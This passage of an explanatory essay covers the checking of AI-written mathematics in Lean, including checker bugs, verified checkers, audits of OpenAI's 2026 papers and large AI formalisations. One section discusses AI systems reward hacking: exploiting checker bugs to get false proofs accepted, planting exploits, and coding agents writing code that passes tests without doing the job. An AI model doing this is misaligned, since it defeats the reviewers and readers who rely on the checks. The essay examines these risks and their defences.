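The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that false proofs occur at random, but an attacker can search for one that works. With a million independent attempts at those odds, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who understands the checkers can do far better than guess, but a search can succeed only if the necessary combination of faults exists. Updating nanoda alone would have stopped the Collatz disproof, even with the bug still in Lean's kernel.

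### A checker with its own proof

Having several checkers is less convincing than proving that one of them is correct. Breitner first tried to build a checker that would use a simpler logical system, based on set theory, to justify each of its steps. This would have shown that each proof it accepted was sound, but would not have proved the checker correct in general. Claude started writing it on 30 July, following Breitner's instructions. After some weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

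Its successor, con-leche, has a proof that covers every input. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof gives Lean's expressions a meaning in set theory. Roughly, each type stands for a set, and each expression of that type for a member of the set. The type `False` stands for the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would have to stand for a member of the empty set, which has no members.

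This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, and con-leche still executes about 30% fewer instructions on Mathlib than the official kernel.

The proof still assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent, and some such assumption is unavoidable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to use something outside it. Hales notes that the known translation of a closely related type theory into set theory uses the standard axioms together with a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have studied these cardinals for a long time without finding a contradiction, but this is only empirical evidence of consistency.

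Lean's official kernel also checked con-leche's proof, even though bugs in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. This circularity is less serious than it looks, because the known bugs needed a specially constructed input and other checkers can go through the same proof. But someone who suspected Claude of planting an exploit in the proof could not rely on the official kernel alone.

A proof about con-leche's source code also does not cover the compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program. This is Thompson's problem again, and the faults in Lean's runtime show that the risk is real. In response, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron faithfully carries out con-leche's checking algorithm. The two programs deliberately share a design, so con-ron adds little protection against a mistake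 in the reasoning behind con-leche. It does protect against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime, because Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same faults. Both programs still depend on the hardware, and con-ron's proof depends on Aeneas representing the Rust code correctly.

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has come with both of these checkers, along with nanoda and lean4lean. One command runs a project through all four, the official kernel, and a variant of that kernel designed to stop when it detects memory corruption. De Moura warns that the present method won't scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. Until the developers find a more efficient method, the proofs that people are least able to read will also be the hardest to check with several checkers.

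### Whether an AI system would cheat

All this effort assumes that a person or an AI system might submit a proof built to exploit a bug. Xena mentions the view that Lean's approval means little because AI systems will "reward hack", looking for whatever gets a proof accepted. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unprompted, and says the apparent examples were publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky.

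Breitner is well placed to hear about such cases, but he would hear only about those that somebody noticed. Kumar's project and the OpenAI agent's exploits show that AI systems can already do this when people want them to. Training a system to get proofs accepted would reward it for doing this unprompted, and AI coding agents already sometimes write code that passes its tests without doing the job. But the concern is much narrower than the view Xena describes. To pass off a false theorem, an AI system would now need a proof that gets past every checker its readers run, including two with proofs of their own, before anyone found and fixed the bugs the proof relied on.

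## OpenAI's 2026 papers and the Lean code that came with them

OpenAI released AI-written mathematics three times between August and October 2026: ten results on 1 August, a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations on 8 September, and 722 papers on 6 October. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out as Lean code without a paper, so there was only one argument to check. OpenAI published its results as papers in ordinary prose, many with Lean code. A paper is easier to learn from than Lean code, but readers may assume that Lean has checked it when the code proves the theorem another way or proves a different theorem.

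### Ten results and a human audit

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an unreleased model found the arguments for the August results, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. Finding the solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000 in model usage. The results include new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, the claim that certain groups are determined by algebras built from them. OpenAI credited the arguments to its system but took responsibility for their correctness.

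noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file in the Lean repository that lists twelve main results, with the name of each Lean theorem and the axioms it uses. Anyone comparing the formal statements with the written ones can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so at that point AI agents had done the reviewing.

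People then began to read the papers. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collects 18 assessments, one to three for each of the ten chapters. Some reviewers recalculated constants or worked through lemmas, while others looked at the proof's structure, the literature it cites or how well it matches the Lean statements.

The audit sorts the outcomes into four kinds. A confirmed error requires a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated assumption or a counterexample. An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification. An expository omission is a missing derivation that a reader can supply without changing the claim. "Verification incomplete" means nobody has checked a step closely enough to judge it. Ordinary referee reports often don't separate this last category from approval, so a referee who reports no errors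 may have rebuilt the whole proof or only skimmed it.

The audit ended with no confirmed error in a main result, but the depth of checking varied. One reviewer recalculated the central constant in the sphere-packing chapter (½ log₂(2π/e), or about 0.6044) and got the same value, but did not rederive all the surrounding estimates. Three chapters had only one assessment each.

An early audit, to which Sienicki and Sienicki contributed, mistakenly objected that a formula in the chapter on quantum games had a probability the wrong way round. The formula was about the chance of failure, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a letter. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to be about the chance of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the manuscript, and the auditors withdrew it. Several AI readers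 working from the same extracted text could easily have agreed on the same mistaken objection.

The chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture has the most serious open questions. The conjecture gives the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the largest area is 4.5. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to verify independently, but offered no counterexample. The Lean code for the chapter's main result contains no `sorry`, so if its formal statement matches the written theorem, the theorem is true, and the reviewer's doubts concern only whether the written argument establishes it.

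Later research has supported some of the results. OpenAI's chapter on lattices, which are regular grids of points, proved that in n dimensions it is hard to find a grid point that is at most n^(1/400) times as far from a given target as the closest one. A later paper by Z. Song raised this factor to almost n^(1/8). Any point that meets OpenAI's tighter bound also meets Song's looser one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if both use the same definitions and assumptions.

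In another paper, S. Zhou gives a counterexample to Connes's conjecture, found independently of OpenAI but with the help of one of its models. The counterexample is a single pair of groups, whereas OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family. Zhou's result would still refute the conjecture if OpenAI's proof contained a mistake, but it does not confirm OpenAI's stronger theorem.

Sienicki and Sienicki disclose that they took part in the reviews they assess and used AI to help write the article, so it is a careful report by participants, not an outside assessment. The audit also treats originality as a separate question from correctness, and a proof kernel cannot settle disputes about credit. Its reviewers thought the chapter on arithmetic circuits was very probably correct, but wanted it to distinguish its new constructions from the established methods it uses. The title of Howlett's article,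 *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, indicates that others were harsher about the release as a whole.

### One Navier-Stokes theorem with two proofs

In September OpenAI proved that the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that formalising it in Lean took another 17 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problem has versions with and without an outside force, and this result concerns the versions with one. The November result that Tao ranked second does not use an outside force.

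For comparison, John D. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from the old estimate that formalising a textbook page takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, people would have needed 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper.

The announcement was part of a race. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Clay problems. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted results on related equations the day before OpenAI's announcement, and held back another because its Lean check was unfinished. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) compares Lean's role here to a time-stamp that lets mathematicians claim a theorem before writing it up in a way others can follow.

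The Lean kernel checks that the code proves its formal theorem. If that theorem is a faithful version of the one in the paper, the paper's theorem is true. The paper's written argument could still be invalid, because a true theorem can have an invalid proof, as the four-colour theorem did for eleven years.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of how a formalisation can differ from the written proof. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, together with a wrong proof. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1 but the wrong product equals −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted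 the formalisation might have concluded that the written proof was right.

They then compared OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper with its Lean code and found two places where the arguments differ. In one, the paper solves an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction and both functions are periodic in two directions. Lemma 8.6 uses m + 4 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of φ. The closest theorems in the Lean code are weaker because they need m + 5 derivatives of F.

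The paper's written estimate seems to be right despite this mismatch, though a human reader has checked it and Lean has not. The check splits F into waves with different frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most a constant divided by (1 + |k|)^(m + 4). Solving the equation multiplies this by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times |k|^m. That leaves at most a constant divided by (1 + |k|)³. The sum of these terms over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite because the exponent is greater than 2. The target exponent in the Lean proof is 4, which also works but uses one more derivative.

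The other mismatch is in a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations have the same velocity. The paper and the Lean code bound the same integral by different expressions, and the paper's bound does not follow from Lean's. The paper also relies on a published theorem about a standard operator, while the Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operator.

Such differences are to be expected because an AI system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, and the kernel doesn't compare that proof with the paper's. If the paper's argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from that argument. OpenAI said the code formalises "the results presented in" the paper, which is a weaker claim than saying it formalises the paper's proofs.

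Programmers have a similar problem with comments, the notes that explain code to human readers. A compiler ignores comments, so a program can work correctly while its comments describe an older version. That doesn't matter to someone who only runs the program, but it may mislead someone who has to modify it. Similarly, a mathematician who needs only the main Navier-Stokes theorem can rely on the Lean proof once people have checked the formal statement, but one who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere has to check the written argument or settle for the weaker version in Lean.

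Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They conclude that it needs the same refereeing as any other paper, which is right for anyone who wants to learn from it or reuse its lemmas. Their comparison also suggests that AI can help with refereeing. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes, but they then had to confirm it by hand, which they call "delicate and highly time consuming".

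They also present a theoretical result that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, a classic problem that no algorithm can solve. So no program can faithfully translate every possible text. But this result covers only the worst case and doesn't measure how often AI mistranslates the papers that mathematicians actually write.

### What Lean checked in the October papers

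OpenAI published the October papers on GitHub with rules for revising and citing them, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 papers about 372 problems. Torres cites Quanta's count of 377 results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%.

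Counts of the papers with Lean code vary because people have counted different things. OpenAI reports 300 formalised main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to a report in The Verge cited in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The total is presumably 719 rather than 722 because OpenAI had already withdrawn three. Leech and colleagues also give 42%, for results with a complete Lean proof. In his Xena post, Buzzard says around 45% of the 722 papers came with "some Lean code", which would be about 325, but elsewhere in the post he puts the number of theorems with Lean code at 290. A figure of 162 has also appeared. It would be 44% of the 372 problems, so it may be a count of problems rather than papers.

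Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 papers, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company released the papers before some of the formalisations were finished.

Buzzard's example is paper 194, which presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960. The conjecture is that a ring's multiplicity, a number that measures one aspect of its complexity, cannot fall when the ring is enlarged in a certain way. The paper's proof is meant to cover every case, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard still considers impressive. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mathstodon, believes that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, has the same defect.

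Comparator would not reveal this mismatch if its trusted file contained the corollary. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the paper.

The first errors to come to light were in papers without Lean code. On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, but none had checked these papers. The theorems may still be true even though the arguments for them failed.

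*OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had warned readers that some of the unformalised results might contain errors. By 10 October, 14 more papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level. These numbers are not an error rate because nobody had checked all the papers.

The way OpenAI obtained the results is another reason for caution about the unformalised ones. According to Leech and colleagues, the model attempted about 4,000 problems and claimed results on 372. If, for example, OpenAI's screening missed 1% of the failed attempts, about 37 of the released results would be false, or one in ten. OpenAI had already misjudged one of its proofs in an earlier exercise called First Proof, considering it likely to be correct until experts criticised it. When a result's main theorem has a Lean proof,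 Lean's kernel does the screening, and a failed attempt has almost no chance of getting through.

Little public confirmation has appeared since October. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not run all the necessary tests on many of the papers. He had no reason to expect the tests to fail, and nothing prevented anyone from running them.

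### Numerical, symbolic and formal evidence

Many AI-written proofs come with evidence weaker than a complete Lean proof, such as a numerical calculation. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had to grade 228 submissions to a contest about formulas for constants such as π and e. The submissions contained 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. The organisers ranked the evidence on a "trust spectrum", from numerical checks at the bottom, through symbolic calculation by computer algebra systems, to formal proof at the top.

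A numerical check compares the two sides of a formula to many decimal places, but the sides may be unequal however many places agree. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is 262,537,412,640,768,743.999999999999…, with twelve nines after the decimal point, but it is not a whole number. A computer algebra system manipulates the formula itself, which avoids rounding, but it may apply a rule where the rule doesn't hold, such as replacing √(x²) with x when x is negative. A proof assistant makes the user prove that the conditions for each step are met.

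Sorani and colleagues classified each submission by the weakest kind of computer evidence it relied on. This is sensible, because formally proving nine steps out of ten doesn't help if the tenth is only a numerical coincidence. But their spectrum ranks how strongly a statement was checked, not whether it was the right statement to check. For example, Paper 194 has the strongest kind of evidence for Corollary 5.4 but only a written argument for Lech's conjecture.

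Counting compiled files can also mislead. Cook asked Claude for a Lean proof of a theorem about partial fractions and pasted the error messages back after each failed attempt. After 11 rounds the code compiled, but it still had five gaps marked `sorry`. In the Ramanujan contest, a script looked for such markers and for added axioms. Lean code that used them to assume known theorems without proof could earn at most a "partial" grade, and code whose definitions did not match the problem counted as having major issues.

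Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the files stating a theorem for comparator contain the placeholder `sorry` on purpose, so searching for the word produces false alarms.

The contest organisers also tested whether AI models could grade submissions. Three of the smaller current models read the submitted code, including Lean code, and agreed with the human verdict 54.2% of the time. A grader who always gave the most common human verdict would have done equally well. When the organisers also gave the models test results and summaries of the files, agreement rose to 63.3%, and the share of verdicts that wrongly passed flawed code fell from 23.6% to 11.7%. The same kind of information made the models stricter on written proofs but no more accurate overall. Stronger models might do better. The human graders had also used AI tools, so their verdicts are not a fully independent standard.

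### Who should spend time on the checking

OpenAI's model spent an average of about three hours on each of the October results, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Traditional refereeing is much slower. If an expert needed two weeks for each of the 722 papers, refereeing them all would take about 28 years of full-time work.

Several groups of mathematicians objected to being left with this work. On 11 September, before the October release, more than two dozen Fields medallists had signed a declaration that AI companies' push to use mathematical problems as a benchmark was harmful to mathematics. After the release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, responds by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove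 all those strange identities. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, but thinks people who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them.

The comparison with Ramanujan fairly answers the complaint that nobody asked for the work, but not the complaint about volume, since Hardy had only one correspondent to read. DeMillo and Lipton argue that posting a result is different from submitting it to the processes mathematicians use to vet and absorb new work. Mathematicians who submit a paper to a journal usually expect to answer questions about it and revise it.

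Gusev and Bernal Neira make a more specific version of this argument from their own experience. They set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation and physical science, and within weeks had output that would take them at least several months to review. They point out that publishing relies on authors checking their own work before reviewers do. Authors who produce more than they can read can't do that first check, and additional reviewers do not replace it.

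The October papers list only "OpenAI" as their author, which Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the Proofs and Prompts article, considers highly unusual in mathematics. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but says that believing them without having studied the proof is "basically an appeal to authority". That is true, but the authority depends on whether the proof has been formalised. A sceptical reader of a Lean proof relies on software that anyone can run again and on people who have compared the formal and informal statements. If the proof is unformalised and its author is anonymous, the reader has little to rely on except the company's reputation.

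OpenAI could have done much more of the easier checking before it released the papers. Comparing the 290 formal statements with their papers would have revealed the 38 or so that did not match, and a clear label on each paper would have shown readers what Lean had checked. This work takes expertise, but far less than refereeing the proofs, and it is part of what an author should check first. OpenAI has at least consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, on how to release results, and has promised to improve the citations and exposition in future papers.

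Once someone has compared the statements, mathematicians can choose which of the formalised papers to study for their ideas. But if a long AI-written solution has no Lean proof, someone who has worked on the problem for years must either spend weeks checking it or carry on and risk solving a problem that is already solved.

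## Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

On 4 September 2026, a month before OpenAI released its 722 papers, Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

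Few mathematicians doubted the theorem. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise it, was already 99.9% sure of the existing proof, and writes in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing". But the agents also produced a very large piece of software, and anyone who wants to use it faces problems familiar to programmers.

### Too big for an ordinary computer

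Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code before the announcement. In his Xena post, he describes putting it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, in case it deleted his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on that machine, or more than three times as long per line. Buzzard then ran comparator, which confirmed that the code proves the right statement.

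The agents also needed better organisation. In early attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which, so that agents can decide what to prove next. It also keeps a plain-language description of each statement, so that agents can find and reuse it. Storing statements and proofs in separate files speeds up compilation, much as programmers separate a component's interface from its implementation. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before working on it, which caught several false statements early.

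Claude also relied on code that people had written to be reused. Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. A solution for an exponent gives a solution for each of its divisors, since aᵐᵏ = (aᵐ)ᵏ, so it is enough to rule out 4 and the odd primes. Xena Project explains that Claude's main argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez had already formalised the theorem for the odd "regular" primes, which include all the odd primes below 17 because the smallest irregular prime is 37. Claude adapted 106 files from their project and Buzzard's.

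### The sphere-packing code

It is less clear whether anybody will reuse Claude's code. A dispute over another AI formalisation had already raised this question earlier in the year. In March 2024 Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska started a project to formalise Viazovska's theorem on sphere packing in 8 dimensions. Loeffler (2026) recounts in *Formalizing modular forms* that the team invited AI companies to contribute. Math, Inc. sent a few small contributions, went silent for a long time, and then in February 2026 sent a complete proof from its AI system, Gauss.

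The team had expected to finish the work themselves. Scientific American reports that they had planned to base an undergraduate's thesis on part of it. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said that in the excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences.

*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's aim as a proof that others could read, maintain and reuse. Working from the team's plan and existing code, Gauss expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days. A further pass cut this to 60,000, and the clean-up was harder than generating the proof. Loeffler gives different figures, 200,000 lines cut to 50,000, and calls the code's quality "not brilliant (but not terrible either)". For the proof in 24 dimensions, Math, Inc. (2026) had Gauss prune the code itself, which removed about 60%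 of it.

Shortening a formal proof like this is safer than shortening an ordinary program. If the statement and its definitions stay the same and Lean accepts the new version, the theorem is as well established as before. A programmer who removes 60% of a program usually has only a test suite to show that it still does the same job.

But a shorter proof isn't necessarily a useful one. In April, Hariharan and colleagues were cleaning up Gauss's 8-dimensional code to meet Mathlib's standards. By October, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reported that the cleanup had been more trouble than it was worth, and that it was better to discard the code and rewrite it properly, still with plenty of help from AI.

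### What Mathlib asks of a contribution

According to Hales, Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors. Lean checks whether proofs are valid, so Mathlib's human reviewers can focus on whether other people will be able to build on a contribution and maintain it. Reviewers of ordinary software also have to look for bugs.

One requirement is generality. Gauss sometimes proved special cases of results that Mathlib already had, such as facts about bell curves of particular widths, and it once proved that 4 = 2 + 2. These duplicates are valid, but each is one more thing for maintainers to repair when the library changes. Claude likewise proved the deep theorems behind Fermat's Last Theorem only in the cases that the argument needed. That was a sensible way to reach the goal in 11 days, but a number theorist who needs another case will have to prove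 that case separately. Anthropic accepts that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would take.

Another requirement is that each new definition should come with the basic lemmas people need to use it. Gauss introduced many small definitions with few or no such lemmas. It also wrote single proofs hundreds of lines long, which are slow to compile and hard to repair. But Gauss did go beyond what the sphere-packing theorem strictly required by proving a general result about modular forms, the functions central to Viazovska's proof.

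The choice of definitions matters more than any single proof. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Discussion* (2025), a record of Lean users' conversations, Joseph Myers argued that people who build a part of Mathlib also build a shared understanding of why it is set up that way. A person who keeps running into difficulty with an awkward definition will eventually change it. Myers feared that an AI system might instead write, and even polish, a thousand proofs that work around the definition without ever flagging it as a problem.

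Avigad and colleagues conclude that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." They worry that a rushed effort would waste millions of dollars and discourage people from doing the work well. There is already pressure to hurry. Hales reports that Jared Lichtman launched a project in September to translate all known mathematics into formal code, and asked people to imagine the next trillion lines.

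The conclusion is reasonable for theorems that nobody doubts, where reuse is most of the benefit, but too strong for results whose proofs are in question. Buzzard hopes that autoformalization will expose incomplete arguments in the Langlands program, a large area of modern number theory where some papers assume results "known to the experts". Even an ugly formal proof that nobody reuses could settle whether such a paper is right. Avigad and colleagues themselves say the check on correctness played a key role in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result.

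### Definitions that nobody has read

The definitions have to be right for both purposes. Anthropic's final theorem is easy to check because it matches the version of Fermat's Last Theorem already in Mathlib, which avoids the mistake with zero in Buzzard's example. Mathlib also already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Alpöge's proof. For many other theorems, somebody has to write the definitions first. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture is long because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts in it, such as the cycle class map.

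The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem whose human proof had a gap until 2004. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of about 43.1 million lines. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, report that AI agents produced it in 24 days, directed by mathematicians and engineers and using existing formalisations.

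The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial, because they contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. People therefore need to read only one line for every 7,700 lines of proof, so the kernel has saved them an enormous amount of work. But 5,600 lines of technical definitions are still a lot to read. When Buzzard wrote in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no infinite family.

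### When a proof supports a definition

Buzzard adds that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. The argument is partly correct, though it sounds circular.

Under the classification, every finite simple group is on a certain list. A much smaller theorem of the same form is that every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7. If someone types 9 in place of 7, the statement becomes false and cannot be proved, because the prime 7 is missing from the list. But if someone adds 9 and keeps 7, the statement is still true and provable, though weaker than intended.

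A proof of the classification therefore shows that no finite simple group is missing from the formal list. This is very strong evidence that the sporadic groups are defined correctly. Suppose the code defines 26 particular groups and the infinite families are right. Each of the 26 real sporadic groups must then match a different definition, so every definition describes a sporadic group. At worst, some names are swapped. The proof is much weaker evidence about the infinite families, because a definition that accidentally included extra groups would only make the theorem easier to prove.

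The remark also depends on mathematicians already knowing that the theorem is true. For an open problem such as the Hodge conjecture, a successful proof might be a sign that the problem was misstated. Imagine 1,000 AI-written statements of open problems, of which 100 contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove. If AI systems prove 90 of the flawed statements and 45 of the 900 faithful ones, two-thirds of the proofs will be of the wrong theorem. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone should read the definitions with particular care when a famous problem is unexpectedly solved.

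Definitions that appear only inside a proof get even less support. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare parts of Claude's code with the papers it follows, and a second agent challenge the first one's report. The central step in Wiles's argument is that certain elliptic curves (curves given by cubic equations) are "modular". The textbook definition Claude was following is geometric and involves a map onto the curve from a standard curve. Claude's definition instead requires a modular form whose coefficients match numbers found by counting the curve's points modulo primes.

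Asher found no theorem in the code connecting the two definitions. Claude's definition was enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the audit found no mathematical error. But a mathematician who saw the word "modular" in the code and wanted to use the geometric map would first have to prove that connection.

Later work can test a definition in ways that the original proof did not. Monstrous moonshine is a theorem connecting the Monster, the largest sporadic group, with functions from number theory. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes a formal proof of moonshine for the Monster as Axiom defined it. If Axiom had swapped the Monster with another sporadic group, this proof should have failed. The proof also uses Axiom's theorem that two different descriptions of the Monster give the same group. A comment in the Zulip Chat Archive notes that proving two formal definitions equivalent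 cannot settle whether either one expresses the informal idea. Still, two people or AI systems are less likely to make equivalent mistakes in very different definitions than to make one mistake in one definition.

### Tau Ceti and Palomar

The code that states Axiom's theorem is in Tau Ceti, a Lean library whose maintainers distrust AI-written definitions by default. People decide what the library should cover and write the rules for reviewing it. AI systems write all the mathematics in it and review one another's contributions. The reviewers are told to look for definitions that mean the wrong thing, statements that are true for trivial reasons, and contributions that only move a difficulty somewhere else. Other rules cover reuse, generality, naming and documentation, which a Mathlib reviewer might also check.

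Tau Ceti's maintainers hope that trust will come as contributors prove further theorems from the definitions and connect them with other parts of mathematics. They don't expect this first review to establish it. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described mathematicians' confidence in a similar way, but in Tau Ceti it is mostly AI systems that use the definitions. This process should work best at catching definitions that are too narrow or simply wrong, because proofs of expected theorems will then fail. A definition that is too broad can go unnoticed for a long time if no theorem built on it depends on excluding the extra cases.

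Tau Ceti also settles part of the dispute over Mathlib by keeping AI output separate. It follows Mathlib's design decisions, but its code won't be submitted there. Mathlib's contributors may take anything they find useful and rework it.

Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, doubts that a large AI-written library can become trustworthy without human experts. Guu, who worked on connecting the moonshine code with Axiom's, warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people rely on definitions that nobody has checked because reviewing them takes much more effort than getting them to compile. The name recalls technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder. Semantic debt is arguably worse in mathematics, since a badly designed program often has visible problems, while a library with a wrong definition may go on compiling.

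Palomar, a public registry that opened on 18 August 2026, covers single results. Tao (2026) presents it in *Palomar* as a help to readers who don't know Lean well enough to check a project's proofs, axioms and statements themselves. According to Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics*, each entry refers to a fixed version of the source files and gives the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the review's comments. Such entries would have helped readers of OpenAI's October papers. An entry for paper 194 would have shown at once that Lean had checked Corollary 5.4 and not Lech's conjecture.

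### When Lean changes

A fixed version is necessary because formal proofs can stop working. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* says future researchers can use lemmas in Lean's library perpetually, but they can do so only if somebody keeps the code up to date.

*The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, gives a small example. The site had 26 Lean files behind its mathematical claims. One stopped compiling with Lean 4.33.0 and another with Lean 4.35.0, which changed how Lean represents a yes-or-no decision, so a command for splitting a proof into two cases no longer worked. Neither theorem was in doubt, and the AIs that write the site repaired both files without changing what either theorem stated. The original files would still have compiled in an older version of Lean, but only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified a version.

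Someone who only wants to recheck a theorem can keep an old version of Lean, but that doesn't help someone who wants to combine libraries that use different versions. The moonshine library used Lean 4.30 and Axiom's used 4.35, so the moonshine developers first proved the combined theorem in a separate folder and later moved their whole library to the newer version. Tau Ceti's maintainers have automated much of the work of updating. A program regularly selects a recent version of Mathlib, AI workers repair whatever it breaks, and the update goes in only after it passes the usual checks.

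Guu's other concern is that an update might change what a theorem means without alerting anyone, because everything still compiles. Suppose a library changed its definition of "prime" to include 1. The theorem that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor would still be true, but only trivially, because 1 divides everything. A one-line theorem that 1 is not prime would serve as a regression test, because it would stop compiling after the change.

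## AI-written patches that pass their tests

In Lean, a regression test like that one supplements a proof. Most software relies only on tests and a colleague's review. AI agents now write changes faster than colleagues can review them, so the decision to accept a change depends more on the tests. The main benchmarks for AI coding also use tests to judge patches, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups re-examined patches that had passed to see how many should have.

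### How SWE-bench judges a patch

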